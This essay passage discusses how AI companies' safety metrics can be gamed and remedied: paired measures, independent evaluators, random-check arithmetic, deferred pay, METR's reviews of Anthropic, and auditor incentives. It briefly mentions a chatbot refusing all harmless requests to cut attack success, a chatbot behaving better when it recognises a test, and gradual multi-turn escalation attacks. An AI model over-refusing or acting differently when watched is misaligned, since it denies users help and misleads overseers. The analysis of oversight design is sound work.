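Pairing a safety indicator with a second measure can expose the easiest way to improve the indicator. The best-known pair is attack success and over-refusal. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends measuring both, giving the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would do well on a test of refusals but would fail to direct a person in crisis towards help. The same approach works for other safety indicators.

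| Indicator | Easy way to improve it | Partner measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Make the chatbot refuse more | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Incidents in the company's log | Leave incidents out | Incidents that outsiders discover |
| Share of reviews finished on time | Read carelessly | Problems a second reviewer finds in a random sample |
| Time taken to fix a weakness | Close the item without fixing it | Share of weaknesses that reappear on a retest |

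Pairing two measures prevents only the shortcuts that the second measure detects. Anthropic warns that a model that handles a user's first message well may respond badly by the fifth if the user escalates gradually. If the attacks and the harmless requests are all single messages, a team can score well on both measures while neglecting long conversations.

Manheim suggests limiting how far staff push any one number by setting a standard to meet instead of a quantity to maximise. This removes the reward for extreme scores but brings back the problems of a threshold. Manheim also describes how a limit on airline crews' working hours became a target when airlines scheduled crews close to the regulators' cap.

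### Who measures, and how the company pays them

Chicago teachers cheated more often when they tested their own pupils, which is a reason to have someone outside the team run the safety test. This requires a second group of skilled staff, who will know the chatbot less well than the people who built its defences.

Company testers who don't report to the team can still lose money by delaying a launch if they own the company's stock. A tester with $2 million in stock loses $100,000 if a warning lowers the share price by 5%, which is five times the imagined team's bonus. One proposal is therefore to pay risk evaluators (the staff who judge whether a model is safe to release) in cash instead of equity.

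The main objection to paying evaluators differently from their colleagues is that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it stands to lose money as a result. Colleagues may also find it easier to accept bad news from people who share their stake in the company. Supporters reply that a company should act on the evidence for a risk, whether or not the evaluator loses money by reporting it. Opponents agree that this would be ideal but doubt that companies work that way.

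The signalling argument depends on evaluators speaking up at their own expense, and stock gives them a reason not to. Cash therefore looks better than stock for staff whose main job is to judge risk, but no study appears to have compared the two.

Cost is a weaker objection to replacing stock with cash for evaluators alone. If a company gives 1,000 technical staff $600,000 each in stock every year, replacing it with cash would cost $600 million a year for all of them and $30 million for 50 evaluators. The company would have to define who counts as an evaluator, and people might hesitate to take a job without a share in the company's growth. Cash would not make evaluators fully independent, since they may hold stock from earlier jobs and hope for promotion from the executives whose launches they judge.

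Anthropic applies a similar principle to outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Most Anthropic employees receive stock awards.

### The arithmetic of random checks

Checking every result thoroughly is expensive, but a company can deter gaming by checking some at random, if the penalty is large enough. Suppose gaming gains a team member the $20,000 bonus, and anyone caught loses the bonus and pays a $40,000 penalty. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected gain is

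20,000(1 − *p*) − 40,000*p* = 20,000 − 60,000*p*

This reaches zero when *p* is one third. In general, for a gain of *G* and a penalty of *F*, gaming stops being profitable when *p* reaches *G*/(*G* + *F*).

The chance of detecting gaming is lower than the share of results the company checks, because a check can miss it. If checks detect gaming half the time it is present, the company has to check two thirds of its results to have a one-in-three chance of detecting it. If they detect it only a quarter of the time, even checking every result isn't enough to reach that chance.

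Raising the penalty allows fewer checks, but it doesn't make the scheme gentler on honest staff. In the table, a check is assumed to catch half of gamed results and wrongly flag 2% of honest ones.

| Penalty on top of the lost bonus | Share of results to check | Honest staff wrongly punished | Loss to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 100% | 2.0% | $40,000 |
| $40,000 | 67% | 1.3% | $60,000 |
| $180,000 | 20% | 0.4% | $200,000 |

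In every row, an honest person who has earned the bonus loses an average of $800. With larger penalties, fewer people are wrongly penalized, but each loses more. Only a more accurate check can reduce the average loss without giving up the deterrent.

A company may also struggle to prove intent, and it shouldn't fine an engineer for an accidental distortion. If it can prove intent in only half the cases it finds, the average penalty falls from $40,000 to $20,000 and the required chance of detection rises to one half. Employment law may limit the penalty to losing future pay or the job.

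The calculation also assumes that staff know the odds and care only about money. Many people wouldn't cheat at any odds, while others underestimate their chance of getting caught. Announcing the checks and publishing how many took place would help correct that underestimate.

### Deferred pay and clawback

Companies discover some gaming only after they have paid the bonus. A company can defer part of the bonus and cancel it if evidence of gaming emerges, or pay it immediately and claw it back. Deferral is easier to enforce because the company doesn't have to recover money the employee may have spent.

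Both methods raise the chance of detection by allowing more time for it. If an inflated score has a 15% chance of being discovered within a year and a 40% chance within three, a three-year wait raises the imagined team's chance of being caught above the one-third threshold.

Deferring pay costs the company more because employees value later payments less. An employee who discounts the future by 15% a year values $10,000 due in three years at about $6,600 today, so the company would have to promise about $15,200 to match the value of $10,000 paid now. If staff lose their deferred pay whenever an incident occurs, they also have a reason to hide incidents throughout those three years. The company should therefore cancel deferred pay for tampering or concealment, but not for honestly reporting bad news.

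Banks adopted these methods widely after the 2008 financial crisis. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns had received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales since 2000, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. The executives kept that money when both banks collapsed in 2008.

In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set a standard that banks should defer a substantial part of senior staff's bonuses, such as 40% to 60%, for at least three years. British regulators later required banks to be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, starting with bonuses awarded in 2015.

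Clawback at Wells Fargo took pay from executives but had not prevented years of gaming by their staff. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The board cancelled or recovered about $69 million of pay from the chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank. It did so only after regulators fined the bank in September 2016, nearly three years after the Los Angeles Times had reported on the sales pressure.

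The effect of the new pay rules on banking is hard to isolate because regulators also made banks hold more capital in the same years. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) finds that, in theory, moderate deferral requirements can make managers take more care over risk, but very strict ones backfire. Delaying pay for much longer makes it more expensive for the bank to provide, so the bank offers weaker incentives.

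### Using indicators to learn, not to reward

A company can also measure safety without tying bonuses to the results. The team would then earn nothing extra by deleting hard prompts, and it would want to keep them because they help it find what to fix.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and others in American aviation report hazards and errors. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Investigators can learn from these reports about hazards they might otherwise discover only after a crash.

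The main objection is that employees then have a reason to neglect all safety work in favor of product work that earns bonuses, which is the multitask problem again. The company could also weaken product bonuses, which may reduce sales, or follow Holmstrom and Milgrom and give safety work to separate staff on fixed salaries. Separate staff help less when safety depends on choices that product engineers make every day.

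Employees also have to believe a promise not to use the numbers. Amazon employees inflated their token counts even though the company said the totals did not affect reviews. A developer could make its promise more credible by withholding individual and team results from the managers who set pay, though those managers would then know less about the work they were judging.

### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

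None of these designs stops a company's leaders from misreporting its safety to the public, so developers have begun to let outsiders check their claims. Anthropic's arrangements with METR have changed considerably during 2026.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and didn't think it adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

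*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The three METR researchers thought the claim was probably right, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they believed Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

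This is direct evidence from an AI developer that published material can give too favorable an impression, though it doesn't show that anyone left out the examples to create that impression. The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

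Anthropic has since granted wider access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether the removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need permission to publish.

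METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If pay or a launch had depended on staying below the threshold, someone inside the company would have had a reason to prefer the conclusion that the models had not crossed it.

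Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications, but the objections about staffing and revocable authority still apply. METR's disagreements with Anthropic show that it is willing to criticise the company, but it might still miss a problem that Anthropic wanted to hide.

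### Plans for wider audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a more formal system with four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice and would be the baseline for all frontier developers. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

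Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A voluntary agreement should bring in auditors sooner. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in early December to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Independent board committees are also to review compliance by the end of January, but the companies only "will aim to" hold the review meetings, according to the White House wording quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers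 of AI accord on Thursday*.

MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the federal task force behind the agreement, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance. This would make gaming by staff harder, since the auditors would bypass the managers whose results they check. It would help less against gaming that benefits the whole company, unless officials used their power to verify compliance.

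### Whether companies can game the auditors' checklist

An audit result, whether a pass or a list of completed items, is another safety indicator that companies can game. If a checklist requires a held-out test, a developer might satisfy it with 50 old prompts that nobody has updated. A company that writes the standards it is audited against can make them easy to meet. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and want auditors to choose their own measures instead of approving the company's.

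Auditors may also have a reason to go along with gaming, because the company they audit usually hires and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a two-year experiment with environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

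This is strong evidence that the terms on which auditors work affect what they report. The finding may apply imperfectly to AI, because a second auditor can measure the same chimney's emissions but may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar protections, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for research on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

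Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that nobody can write "rules that cannot be gamed by those determined to game them", so companies need staff who care about the purpose of the rules. That is a good reason not to rely on audits alone. But people who care about safety can still fool themselves about a favourable score, and a retest by someone else would catch the mistake.

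### The imagined team's new scheme

The hypothetical company can combine several of these remedies. Its current rule pays each member $20,000 if the attack success rate is 2% or lower, and the new scheme would also pay each member at most $20,000.

| Part | Amount per member | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $4,000 | Nothing beyond doing the job |
| Test results | Up to $8,000 | $200 for each successful attack below 40 in 1,000, minus $100 for each refused harmless request above 20 in 1,000 |
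| Judgment | Up to $8,000 | A committee's view of new attacks discovered, problems reported and launches delayed for good reason |

A separate test group writes new prompts for every release and shows them to the team only after scoring. The group reports to the board's safety committee, and its members receive cash instead of stock. The company holds back half of each bonus for three years and cancels it only for tampering or concealment. An outside auditor reruns randomly selected tests and searches a sample of conversations for incidents missing from the log.

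Suppose 18 attacks succeed against the next chatbot, and it refuses 25 harmless requests. Each member earns 22 × $200 − 5 × $100, or $3,900, from the test results. If the chatbot refused everything, members would earn nothing for this part.

Hiding one successful attack now gains a member at most $200, compared with $20,000 for a member of a team just above the old threshold. If hiding *a* attacks still costs each member the equivalent of $250 × *a*², hiding even one costs more than it gains. Wholesale tampering with the tests could gain a member up to $8,000. If those caught lose that money and pay a $40,000 penalty, tampering is no longer profitable on average once the chance of detection reaches one sixth, compared with one third under the old bonus.

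The team can still game the scheme in subtler ways. It will see each year's prompts after scoring, so it may learn what the test group tends to write and harden the chatbot against little else. It can make the chatbot refuse kinds of harmless requests that the test leaves out. If the chatbot behaves better when it recognises a test, the team has no financial reason to report it. Members can also exaggerate their discoveries to the committee, or find a dangerous attack in November and withhold it until January if this year's share of the bonus already looks safe.

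Executives have more room to game the score than the team does. They set the test group's budget and decide when it receives the finished chatbot. If they hand it over three days before the launch, the group may have time to test single messages but not long conversations. The score would be accurate for everything tested, and the executives could blame the schedule for the missing tests.
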